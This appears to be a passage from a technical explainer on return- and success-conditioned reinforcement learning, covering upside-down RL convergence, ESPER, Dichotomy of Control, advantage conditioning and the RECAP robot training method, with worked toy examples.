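The method divides every return by 10 and labels each attempt a success with the resulting probability. The sure option always returns 6 points, so about 60% of those attempts are labelled successes. Winning gambles are always labelled successes and losing ones never are, so 40% of the gambles count as successes. A policy conditioned on the label takes the sure option 60% of the time and averages 5.2 points. Losing gambles now lower the gamble's success rate in proportion to how often they occur, whereas they would have no effect on a policy conditioned on a return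 of 10 points.

The table compares this faithful label with two thresholds.

| What counts as success | Sure option | Action-influence | Alignment | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 50% | – | – | 5.00 |
| Faithful random label | 60% | 0.04 | 1 | 5.20 |
| At least 6 points | 71% | 0.18 | 1 | 5.43 |
| At least 10 points | 0% | 1.00 | −1 | 4.00 |

A threshold of 6 does better than the faithful label, and a threshold of 10 does worse than not conditioning at all. Russo derives a formula that accounts for both results. With a tilde marking the quantities that belong to the proxy, and $A(s,\pi)$ standing for the average real advantage of a policy's actions,

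$$\frac{A(s,\tilde\pi_+)}{A(s,\pi_+)} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \mathrm{Corr}_{a \sim \beta}\big(A(s,a),\, \tilde A(s,a)\big)$$

The left side is the gain in real return from conditioning one action on the proxy, divided by the gain from conditioning it on the faithful label. The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions than the faithful label does. The correlation is the *alignment*, which measures whether actions that do well on the proxy also do well on the real objective. If it is negative, conditioning on the proxy makes the policy worse.

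At a threshold of 6, every sure attempt succeeds instead of 60% of them, while the gamble still succeeds 40% of the time. This widens the gap between the actions' success rates without changing their order. The square root is about 2.1, so the gain is about 0.43 points instead of 0.2. At a threshold of 10, the square root is 5, but only the worse action succeeds, so the alignment is −1 and the return falls by 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. Of the criteria in the table, this one changes the policy most and does the most harm, so a large change in the policy is a good sign only if the criterion measures what one wants.

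Russo shows the same pattern in a slot machine with 100 arms and rewards between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are nearly always close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly near 0 or near 1, to a degree that varies from arm to arm. The behaviour policy pulls all the arms equally often. Conditioning on a reward above a threshold does much better than the faithful label over a range of moderate to high thresholds. At still higher thresholds, the alignment turns negative because the volatile arms produce most of the highest rewards.

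Suppose, as a simplification, that all 99 ordinary arms follow Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is in the middle of Russo's range. The special arm then exceeds 0.8 in 92% of pulls, compared with 30% for an ordinary arm, but it exceeds 0.99 in only 1.5% of pulls, compared with 6.4%. The average reward is 0.504 without conditioning, 0.507 with the faithful label, 0.512 with a threshold of 0.8 and 0.501 with a threshold of 0.99. Even with the 0.8 threshold, the policy's average reward is far below the special arm's 0.9, because the behaviour policy pulls that arm only 1% of the time.

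A stricter threshold also leaves fewer successes to learn from. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this trade-off on a line of squares, where an agent had to learn to move far left or far right. They compared counting every square except the starting one as a success for its side with counting only the outermost squares. The stricter definition did worse with little data but better with a lot.

Conditioning on the faithful label can improve behaviour very slowly if the range of possible returns is wide. Suppose attempts elsewhere in the task can lose 90 points, so the scale must run from −90 to 10. The sure option then gets a success label 96% of the time and the gamble 94%, so conditioning on success raises the policy's average return only from 5 to about 5.01. A threshold avoids this problem but may cause misalignment, which is hard to rule out without knowing how much luck contributes to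 high returns.

The guarantee also holds without random labels. Brun and Sun prove that the expected return from each state still never falls when the $Q/V$ weights use ordinary rewards directly, provided that the rewards are nonnegative and the initial expected return from each state is positive and finite.

### Many goals at once

Eysenbach and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, showing that imitating past successes can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data and perfect training. In their examples, one network learns many goals. The agent tries to reach a given goal and often ends up somewhere else. Training then treats the attempt as a successful example of reaching the place where the agent ended up, so attempts at one goal also become training data for the others.

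Suppose the warehouse cart is asked for a red parcel and a blue parcel equally often. The left lane leads to the red parcel 60% of the time and the blue one 40%. The right lane leads to the red parcel 40% of the time and the blue one 60%. The current policy goes left 90% of the time when asked for red and right 90% of the time when asked for blue, so it fetches the correct parcel in 58% of attempts.

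The combined log contains equally many left and right turns. Of the attempts that ended at the red parcel, 60% went left, so the retrained network goes left only 60% of the time when asked for red. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The retrained network loses some of the old policy's ability to fetch the requested parcel because the log does not record which parcel was requested.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as two steps. Pooling the data averages the policies for all the goals, and conditioning then improves on that average. In the warehouse, averaging lowers the success rate from 58% to 50%, and conditioning raises it to 52%. In their own two-goal example, the two steps together reduce the return by about 13%.

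The same guarantee still holds for the improvement step. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the conditioned policy does at least as well at each goal as the averaged policy, which describes the pooled data. Russo's theorem also compares the new policy with the policy behind the data. The loss appears only when the new policy is compared with the earlier policy for a particular goal, which produced just part of that data. If the agent pursues one fixed criterion while collecting data, no averaging occurs and the guarantee applies to its actual behaviour.

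The same distinction matters for a fixed log that several people produced. Suppose an expert always takes an action that succeeds 90% of the time, a novice always takes one that succeeds 10% of the time, and each contributes half the log. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from the log's average of 50% to 82%, which is still below the expert's 90%.

Averaging across goals does no damage if different goals take the agent through different states, and it can even help if they call for similar actions, because each goal then has more examples. It hurts when different goals take the agent through the same states but require different actions there. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with a simple navigation task in which the agent received one goal nine times as often as the other. The standard method learned a nearly optimal route only to the common goal.

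They correct this with the ratio described earlier, the conditioned probability divided by the cloned one. It replaces the averaged policy with the old policy for the requested goal and keeps only the improvement. In the warehouse, the cart now goes left about 93% of the time when asked for red, and its success rate rises from 58% to 58.6%. In the navigation task, the corrected method learned good routes to both goals. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the goals in a standard set of simulated tasks, the correction improved performance by a median of 62%.

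In tasks with several steps, the ratio alone isn't enough to prove that repeated updates come close to the best policy. It measures how well an action works if the mixture of old policies takes over afterwards, but the policy for the requested goal might continue differently. For their proof, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore also discard an attempt if the policy for the goal it reached would have been much more or less likely to produce it than the policy that actually produced it. They left this filter out of their main experiments. In a separate test on one task, adding it did not reduce performance, even though it discarded many of the training examples.

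## Does repeating the conditioning step lead to optimal behaviour?

One round of conditioning on success may bring an agent only slightly closer to the best policy, so a natural next step is to repeat it. The agent acts, a program filters or relabels the attempts, a network trains on them, and the new network produces the next batch. The result depends on how the loop handles attempts that missed their goal. If it discards them and the success criterion stays fixed, the agent approaches the best policy that uses only actions its first policy sometimes took. Upside-down reinforcement learning instead relabels each attempt with the result it achieved, and the agent can then stop improving well short of the best policy or get worse.

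### Repeating with a fixed criterion

Suppose an agent makes a single choice that either succeeds or fails, and each new network imitates only the successes of the last one. Every round multiplies the odds of one action against another by the ratio of their success rates. In the earlier example, the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, so this ratio is 9. If the first policy picks the good action 10% of the time, the next three pick it 50%, 90% and 98.8% of the time.

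The table applies the same rule to all three single-choice problems from the previous section.

| Problem | Best action's starting probability | Its odds grow each round by a factor of | Rounds until it reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 | 10% | 9 | 4 |
| A perfect action, others succeed half the time | 0.01% | 2 | 20 |
| Success rates of 0.505 and 0.495 | 50% | 1.02 | 230 |

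The last two problems have the same action-influence, 0.0001, so one round makes almost no difference in either. With repetition, the odds of the perfect action double every round and it becomes dominant within 20 rounds, while the two nearly equal arms are slow to separate.

Repetition can also reduce the harm caused by luck. In the gambling example, a model with a target of 1 point takes the small gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17 points. Each time the agent collects new attempts and keeps only those that returned exactly 1 point, half of the small gambles drop out. The gamble's share falls to a fifth and then a ninth, and the average return rises to 0.30 and then 0.61. With a target of 5 points, repetition changes nothing, because only the large gamble can return 5. The agent keeps taking it and averages −5. Repetition makes the agent more likely to meet the criterion, but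 it raises the average return only if the criterion favours actions with higher average returns.

In tasks with several steps, the values themselves change as the agent improves. Brun and Sun write the policy after $k$ rounds as

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{Q_j(s,a)}{V_j(s)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the first policy and $Q_j$ and $V_j$ are the values under the policy of round $j$. The original warehouse shows the effect, with expected returns as the values. After one round, the coin-tossing driver's successor always turns right at the second fork and goes left at the first fork two thirds of the time. The left lane is now worth 3 points and the right lane 2, so each further round multiplies the odds of going left by 1.5. The cart goes left 99% of the time after 11 rounds. The ratio between the lanes was 2 in the first round, but better driving at the second fork added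 a point to both and brought the ratio closer to 1. Dynamic programming finds the same route in one backward pass.

Russo had left open whether the loop converges in general. In October 2026, Brun and Sun proved that it does, and that the expected return from every state approaches the highest that any policy can achieve using only the actions in $\pi_0$.

The proof rests on the fact that expected returns never fall from one round to the next. They also can't exceed the best possible return, so they converge. If some action still had a Q clearly above V at that limit, every further round would multiply its probability by a factor that stays above 1, and the probability would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. So V must equal the highest available Q in every state, which is the Bellman equation for an optimal policy. The loop therefore converges to an optimal policy even though no single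 round takes a maximum over actions.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, nonnegative rewards, and a starting policy with a positive expected return from every state. It also requires expected returns to be finite and well defined under every policy, which holds if later rewards count for less (discounting) or if every attempt is sure to end.

The most demanding assumption is that each round uses exact values. A fixed log can't provide them after the first round, because it records what followed each action under the old policy. The agent therefore has to act again, and with a limited number of attempts it can lose good actions by chance. If the perfect action in the table has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the agent makes 1,000 attempts per round, there is a 90% chance that the first batch doesn't contain it. A policy that copies the successes exactly would then never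 take it again. With the two nearly equal arms and 100 attempts per round, a standard approximation from population genetics gives about a 27% chance that the policy ends up choosing only the worse arm. Russo warns that progress could stall in this way, since nothing in the method forces the agent to explore.

### How many rounds it takes

For a single choice, Brun and Sun prove that the shortfall from the best expected reward is at most $\varepsilon$ once

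$$k \ge \min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

$D$ is the first policy's probability of choosing a best action, and $E$ is the best reward divided by the second best. For the two nearly equal arms and a shortfall of 0.0001, the formula gives 461 rounds, twice the 230 that the loop needs. The second term covers actions so close in value that $\log E$ is nearly zero, where it can be much smaller than the first term because confusing such actions loses little reward.

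With several steps and discounting, the bound grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^p$. Suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's, and the best action in every state is already worth at least half the maximum under the first policy. The explicit formula gives a $p$ of about 98, so for a shortfall of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound exceeds $10^{98}$ rounds, while value iteration needs at most 22. Brun and Sun acknowledge that this worst-case bound may be very loose, so nobody yet has a useful general estimate of how long the loop takes.

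The update already appeared in the 1990s as *reward-weighted regression*, in which an agent imitates its own actions, weighting each by the return that followed. This produces the same $Q/V$ rule. Štrupl and four co-authors proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2022) that it converges when all rewards are positive and the first policy tries every action. They also showed that the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but not how many rounds pass before that begins. Brun and Sun add the explicit counts.

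### Relabelling every attempt

Upside-down reinforcement learning keeps the failures and relabels them. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) showed that repeating this process can fail even with unlimited data and perfect training. The result is for a simplified version in which each command specifies a goal and a number of steps, and the mix of commands stays the same from round to round.

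Their counterexample works like the red and blue parcels in the previous section. The left lane favours red by 60 to 40, and the right lane favours blue by the same margin. The best policy always goes left for red and right for blue, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

If the agent starts with this best policy, one round of relabelling leaves it going left for red only 60% of the time, and its success rate drops to 52%. The next round's data still contain equally many left and right turns, so training produces the same policy again, and the success rate stays at 52% in every later round. An agent that starts by tossing a coin improves from 50% to 52% and then stops improving.

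The alternative is to train only on attempts that fetched the requested parcel. If the agent starts by choosing its actions with coin tosses, the two loops produce the same behaviour in the first round and different behaviour after that.

| Round | Success rate with relabelling | Success rate when training only on requested results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 53.8% |
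| 5 | 52.0% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| Limit | 52.0% | 60.0% |

The cause becomes visible when Štrupl and colleagues rewrite the relabelling update as

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g) \propto \bar\pi_n(a \mid s,h)\;\bar Q_n(s,h,a,g)$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $h$ the number of steps. $\bar\pi_n$ is the policy of round $n$ averaged over all the commands the agent was following, and $\bar Q_n$ is the chance of reaching $g$ after action $a$, averaged in the same way. The average policy is the same for every goal, so it loses whatever the agent had learned about treating red and blue differently. Only $\bar Q_n$ can restore the difference. In the example, $\bar Q_n$ favours the right lane for blue by 60 to 40 in every round, and this preference does not accumulate from one round to the next.

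The 2022 paper generalizes this to a class of environments. If two goals require different actions at the last step, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, the loop cannot converge to the best policy. The average policy would have to go left almost every time to be nearly always right when the goal is red, and go right almost every time to be nearly always right when the goal is blue.

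Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that if training uses only stretches that ran to the end of an attempt and met the command the agent was following, the average policy in the formula becomes the policy for that command. The update is then reward-weighted regression, which converges. The decisive difference between the two loops is therefore whether an attempt may count as a success at something the agent wasn't trying to do. The correction by Eysenbach and colleagues addresses the same fault by putting the old policy for the requested goal back into the formula.

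Relabelling is still useful when success is rare. In a task with 1,000 equally likely goals, an untrained policy that acts at random reaches the goal it was given about once in 1,000 attempts. Reward-weighted regression can learn only from that one success, while relabelling turns all 1,000 attempts into examples.

Practical programs can fall between the two. Srivastava and colleagues stored the agent's best attempts and based new commands on them. If the only returns are 0 and 1 and training uses stretches that run to the end of an attempt, such a store gradually fills with attempts in which the agent was asked for 1 and got 1. Štrupl and colleagues point out that the loop then becomes reward-weighted regression. But the same method can lower the average return if high returns are rare even under the best play, moderate returns are easy to get, and pursuing high returns often leads to low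 ones.

### Environments with little or no chance

Relabelling does no harm in a deterministic environment. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the agent is optimal after one retraining, provided that the first policy gives every action some probability. Optimal here means only that the agent carries out every achievable command. Every recorded route to a goal will work again, so the average policy only affects the choice between equally good actions.

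Later rounds have nothing to improve in this idealized setting. With limited data, they can still help by producing returns that earlier batches lacked, which a person or program can then request.

The 2025 paper also proves that, for any fixed number of rounds and any tolerance, the agent stays within that tolerance of optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. However, the amount of randomness allowed may shrink as the number of rounds grows. For an unlimited number of rounds, the proofs for the plain relabelling loop cover two special cases, one where each relevant command has only one best action in each state and one where attempts can begin in every relevant situation.

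Repeating the conditioning step can lower an agent's success rate. Štrupl and colleagues simulated a small walk among three positions and varied how often chance overrode the agent's move. With little randomness, the success rate rose over the rounds, and with a lot, it fell. At an intermediate level, where chance could alter up to an eighth of the moves, the success rate rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. The best results came within about three rounds.

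The loop can be unstable when the environment is further from deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities shifts the success rate after two rounds by a fixed amount.

The red and blue parcels show how such a jump can happen. Suppose people ask for the red parcel half the time and for a green one half the time, and the agent starts by tossing a coin to choose a lane. The left lane leads to the green parcel once in a million attempts, and the right lane never does. Every green parcel in the data then comes from the left lane, so after one round the agent always goes left when asked for green. It almost never finds the green parcel, but its left turns enter the combined data. After two rounds, it fetches the red parcel 57.1% of the time when asked for it. If only the right lane leads to the green parcel, again once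 in a million attempts, this figure is 47.8%. The two warehouses are practically identical, and making the green parcel even rarer doesn't close the gap between their success rates.

One remedy is to keep the policy from becoming too certain. The Online Decision Transformer (Zheng et al., 2022) continues to train a Decision Transformer on its own new attempts and adds *entropy regularization*, a term that rewards some randomness in the choice of actions. Štrupl and colleagues analyse a simpler substitute that mixes a fixed share $\epsilon$ of uniformly random actions into every new policy. Because every action then keeps some probability, they can prove stability near deterministic environments for unlimited rounds, without the two special cases.

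The random actions make the agent less successful. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and two actions, it picks the better one at most 95% of the time in a deterministic environment, so it succeeds only about 60% of the time in a task that requires ten correct actions in a row. The explicit error bounds also hold only under very narrow conditions. For attempts of five steps with two actions and the same $\epsilon$, they apply only if chance affects fewer than one step in a hundred million. The regularization also doesn't remove jumps elsewhere. In the example with the green parcel, the two success rates would still be 56.0% and 48.4%. Regularization therefore makes the loop more stable where it already works fairly well, but it doesn't solve the averaging problem.

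### One gradient step at a time

The loop with a fixed criterion, as described so far, trains the network in every round until it matches the successful attempts. A developer could instead make one small adjustment to the network's parameters in each round, then collect new attempts. Russo proves that this is REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that moves a policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. Such algorithms are called policy-gradient methods.

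Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters, $\rho$ its success rate, and $\ell$ its average loss when it predicts the actions in successful attempts. If those attempts come from the network with parameters $\theta_0$, then

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell\,\big|_{\theta=\theta_0} = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho\,\big|_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

The left side is the direction in which imitation moves the parameters. The right side is the gradient of the success rate $\rho$, which points in the direction where $\rho$ rises fastest, divided by $\rho$. An average over successful attempts can be computed by weighting successes by one and failures by zero, averaging over all attempts, and dividing by $\rho$. With these weights, the average gradient of the log-probabilities of the actions taken is exactly the gradient of $\rho$. Dividing by $\rho$ changes only the size of the step.

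We can check this with the two actions whose success rates are 0.9 and 0.1. Let $p$ be the probability of the good action, starting at 0.1. The success rate is $0.1 + 0.8p$, which increases by 0.8 per unit of $p$. Dividing that by the current success rate of 0.18 gives 4.44. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so the imitation loss falls at a rate of $0.5/0.1 - 0.5/0.9$ as $p$ increases, which is also 4.44.

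The two procedures differ after the first step. If the developer keeps training on the original successes, the gradient towards the good action shrinks and reaches zero at $p = 0.5$, where the network matches the data. If the developer collects new attempts after each step, the gradient still favours the good action at $p = 0.5$, because the success rate increases by 0.8 per unit of $p$ there. The developer can also choose a procedure between these extremes by varying the number of training steps per batch. Russo notes that collecting and labelling attempts often costs far more than training on them. A full round of success conditioning gets more use out of each batch, and it needs no correction for the age of the data because it trains the network to match the policy behind the old successes.

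In the relabelling loop, minimising the training loss does not necessarily maximise the success rate. When the loop stalls with the agent going left for red 60% of the time, going left for red more often would still increase the success rate, but the training loss is already at its minimum.

All of these loops train a network to predict actions, so the form of the loss doesn't determine whether the result imitates or optimizes. A network trained once on a fixed set of successes imitates them, and its behaviour still depends on how often the earlier policy took each action. If the network's own successes become its next training data, this dependence weakens with every round until the first policy matters only through which actions it made possible. The optimization comes from repeatedly discarding failures by the same criterion. Relabelling removes that selection because it keeps every attempt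 in the data as a success at something.

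## How can a model be conditioned on skill instead of luck?

A return depends on both the agent's behaviour and chance. The usual remedy is to label each attempt with the average return for its behaviour, so that lucky and unlucky attempts at the same thing get the same label. In the gambling example, about half of the log's 200 small gambles returned 1 point and the rest returned −6. Suppose we label every small gamble with the average, −2.5, and likewise label the large gamble −5 and the safe option 1. A model given a target of 1 then always takes the safe option, although its network and training procedure are unchanged.

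It is hard to decide which attempts to average over. Averaging over the whole log gives every attempt the same label, so the model imitates the log, and averaging over single attempts leaves the original returns unchanged. The right groups are obvious in the gambling example but harder to find in Connect Four, where two games are rarely alike. Some researchers train a network to find groups of attempts with similar behaviour, and others train a value function to estimate how well each action turns out on average.

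### ESPER: clusters that reveal nothing about chance

ESPER, the method from *You Can't Count on Luck*, learns the groups. One network reads a trajectory and assigns it to a cluster $I$. A second predicts each action from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts each next state from the history and the cluster. The first two, with parameters $\theta$, minimize

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-c_1 \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I) + c_2 \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)\big]$$

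while the third, with parameters $\phi$, learns to predict the next state as well as it can:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)\big]$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ balance the two terms of $L(\theta)$. The first term favours clusters that reveal what the agent did, and the second penalizes clusters that help predict what the environment did next. A cluster of winning small gambles does badly on the second term, because knowing the cluster makes the win predictable. A single cluster for the whole log does badly on the first. A cluster containing all the small gambles, both wins and losses, does well on both terms.

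A fourth network then learns to predict the return from the cluster by minimizing the squared error $(R - f_\psi(I))^2$, which is lowest when the prediction equals the cluster's average return. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains with these averages in place of returns-to-go, minimizing $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \hat R_t)$. In Connect Four, if a player who always uses the rightmost column wins one game in five and loses the rest, all of that player's games, including the wins, should get a label near −0.6.

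ESPER scored 1.00 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048, matching or beating CQL on all three. Its results also followed the target. In 2048, different targets produced success rates from 30% to 80%, and in Connect Four the target largely determined whether the same network won or lost. A feedforward network given ordinary returns scored only 0.24 on Connect Four, which suggests that the disputed 0.80 for the Decision Transformer is a mistake.

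A deterministic environment has no chance events for the clusters to encode, so each trajectory can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return-conditioning. On the nine standard locomotion datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer averaged 62.7.

ESPER depends on the network that predicts next states. If that network is too weak to detect when a cluster reveals a lucky event, the penalty disappears and the labels reflect luck again. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and the same log allows many different clusterings. Even a perfect clustering only sorts behaviour that is already in the log. In the game 2048, ESPER's learned averages matched the levels of the two players who produced the data, so conditioning on its best target presumably means imitating the expert.

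### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER still uses a return as its final input. Two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and the model then mixes them. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent can pass an obstacle on either side, and mixing the two routes can steer it into the obstacle.

Their model therefore receives the label itself, a list of numbers $z$ that a network computes from the trajectory. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and $z$, under two constraints:

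$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which is zero if one quantity gives no information about the other, and $\tau_{0:t-1}$ is the trajectory before step $t$. Once the history and the current action are known, the label must therefore give no further information about the reward or the next state. In practice, Yang and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. An extra network uses $z$ to distinguish the actual outcome from randomly drawn ones, and the penalty on the labels grows as the network gets better at this.

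Many earlier methods limited how much $z$ could reveal about the future as a whole. Yang and colleagues explain that a strict limit removes information about the agent's own later actions, while a loose one lets through information about luck. Their constraint targets only luck, though it can also remove information about skill. For example, if a driver takes a detour because a lane happens to be blocked, a label that reveals the detour also reveals the blockage, so the constraint forbids that label.

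Since $z$ is not a return, a user can't simply set it to a high value, so the system uses two more networks to choose it. One learns which labels are plausible from the starting state, and the other, a value function $V(z)$, learns the average return of the attempts with a given label. To act, the system samples many plausible labels and conditions the policy on the one with the highest $V(z)$.

Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's expected return then equals $V(z)$, provided the constraints hold exactly, training is perfect and the log matches the environment's true probabilities. As in the theorem behind ESPER, the environment responds as usual within each group of attempts, so copying a group's actions reproduces the whole group, including the unlucky attempts.

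They also found an error in the original ESPER theorem, which allowed policies that use only the current state. Suppose one cluster contains the warehouse routes left-left and right-right, and another contains left-right and right-left. Nothing in the warehouse depends on chance, but a policy without memory, given the first cluster, turns each way half the time at both forks, so half of its routes belong to the second cluster. The corrected theorem requires a policy with memory. The guarantee for Dichotomy of Control holds without memory because it concerns only the average return, which in this example is 1.5 points whether or not the two turns match.

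Yang and colleagues first tested Dichotomy of Control on the two-action problem from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which no target return gives the best policy. With 1,000 samples, the return-conditioned model chose each action half the time, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result at every setting. In FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent often slips sideways, the methods performed about equally when 30% of the logged actions were random. When 70% were random, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over behaviour cloning, but Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. It also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, and its advantage was larger on harder robots such as a humanoid.

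Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not stitch parts of different attempts together. Picking the label with the highest estimated value also tends to favour overestimates, so an error in the chosen label's $V(z)$ could do more damage than an error in a typical label's.

### Conditioning on "optimality"

A more general theory called *control as inference* leads to the same requirement, that the environment's probabilities must stay as they are. It treats acting well as something to infer. Imagine a yes-or-no event $O$, called optimality, whose probability rises exponentially with the return of an attempt. Conditioning on $O$ gives the distribution

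$$P(\tau \mid O) \propto P_\beta(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}$$

where $P_\beta(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the behaviour policy and $R(\tau)$ is its return. An attempt with one point more is about 2.7 times as likely to count as optimal.

It is tempting to read a policy directly off this distribution. But conditioning on $O$ changes every probability in the trajectory, including those of the chance events:

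$$P(s' \mid s, a, O) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,\frac{P(O \mid s, a, s')}{P(O \mid s, a)}$$

In the gambling example, a winning large gamble is $e^{20}$ times as likely to be optimal as a losing one, so almost all large gambles among optimal attempts are wins. The conditioned policy chooses the large gamble 95% of the time and averages about −4.75 points. Russo's guarantee still holds, but only for the probability of $O$, which is an average of exponentials dominated by the biggest wins.

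The correction is to let inference change only the actions. Among all policies, we look for the one whose real attempts, with the real probabilities of winning and losing, come closest to the distribution of optimal attempts. If KL divergence measures the distance, this means finding the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\beta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

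This is the ordinary control problem of getting a high expected return without straying too far from the behaviour policy. In the gambling example, the policy that solves it takes the safe option 97% of the time and averages 0.88 points.

The two versions differ in one place when we compute values backwards from the end of a task:

$$\text{Exact conditioning: } Q(s,a) = r + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big] \qquad \text{Fixed dynamics: } Q(s,a) = r + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

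The left-hand rule gives the large gamble a value of about 4.3, close to its best outcome, and the right-hand rule gives it −5. In a deterministic environment there is only one possible $s'$, so the rules agree. They also nearly agree if we first divide all returns by a large number, but then the policy stays close to the behaviour policy.

### Adding a critic

Several modified Decision Transformers estimate average returns separately. The Critic-Guided Decision Transformer (2023) trains a *critic*, a network that predicts an action's expected return, and uses it to match the expected return of the transformer's actions to the target. ACT computes advantages by dynamic programming and conditions on those instead of returns. UNREST (2023), an uncertainty-aware version for simulated driving, estimates where chance strongly affects the return, cuts trajectories at those points, and conditions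 on the more predictable returns of the segments in between. A critic can be wrong about actions that are rare in the log, and segment returns leave out consequences that arrive after the cut.

Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that conditioning on advantages worked better than conditioning on returns. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The method multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by a function of that action's advantage. If the function is never negative and rises with the advantage, the new policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. For a single choice, the solution of the control problem above has this form, with an exponential function.

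Their method, CFGRL, doesn't carry out this multiplication directly. One network learns to predict actions both with a label $o$ that marks good actions and without any label. Bayes' rule then supplies the rest:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{P_\beta(a \mid s, o)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\right)^w$$

The exponent $w$ is the *guidance strength*. The policy is the behaviour policy at $w = 0$ and the conditioned policy at $w = 1$, and above 1 it moves further in the same direction. A user can change $w$ after training, whereas most comparable methods need a new training run for each degree of caution.

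For the two actions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, guidance strengths of 1, 2 and 3 with success as the label give the same policies as one, two and three rounds of conditioning, but guidance needs no new attempts. The match holds only for a single choice, because in longer tasks each new round also reflects the agent's improved later actions, which guidance can't do.

For robots, CFGRL uses a network that turns random noise into a movement in small steps. At each step, CFGRL computes the network's output with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. Frans and colleagues report that strengthening this guidance improves performance up to a point, after which performance breaks down. For tasks with a goal, they use the goal as the label, so they need no value function. On these tasks, guidance sometimes doubled the success rate of ordinary goal-conditioned cloning.

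### RECAP: a yes-or-no label for robots

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied advantage conditioning to large robot models at the company Physical Intelligence. Its model, also called π\*0.6, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. The training method, RECAP, repeats three steps.

First, robots attempt the task, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. An expert sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

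Second, a value function is trained on all the data collected so far. Each step subtracts one point and a failure adds a large penalty, so the value of a situation on the way to success is roughly minus the number of steps left. The network learns from what followed each situation, and it averages over luck because the data contains many similar situations with different endings.

Third, the program compares the value before and after a stretch of movement to estimate its advantage:

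$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $N$ is 50. If the value function predicts 300 more steps at the start of the stretch and 220 at the end, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the advantage is +30. If a stretch's advantage is above a threshold, the model's input includes the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative". The threshold usually marks about 40% of the robot's own attempts as positive. Expert corrections always count as positive.

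The model then trains on all the data, including the failures, and leaves out the label 30% of the time so that guidance is possible. When the robot works, the label is always positive. Strong guidance pushes movements to extremes and makes the robot too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues normally use a guidance strength of 1, with values of 1.5 to 2.5 where these help. They prefer to raise the threshold for a positive label. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they marked only 10% of the data as positive.

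The model and the value function restart each round from their pretrained versions, which learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Continuing from the previous round's networks risked gradual drift.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the same model before it trained on its own attempts. Successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, which was tested with button-up shirts. Success rates were above 90% on all tasks except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

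| Task | Data per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour; about 90% success at folding and labelling |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

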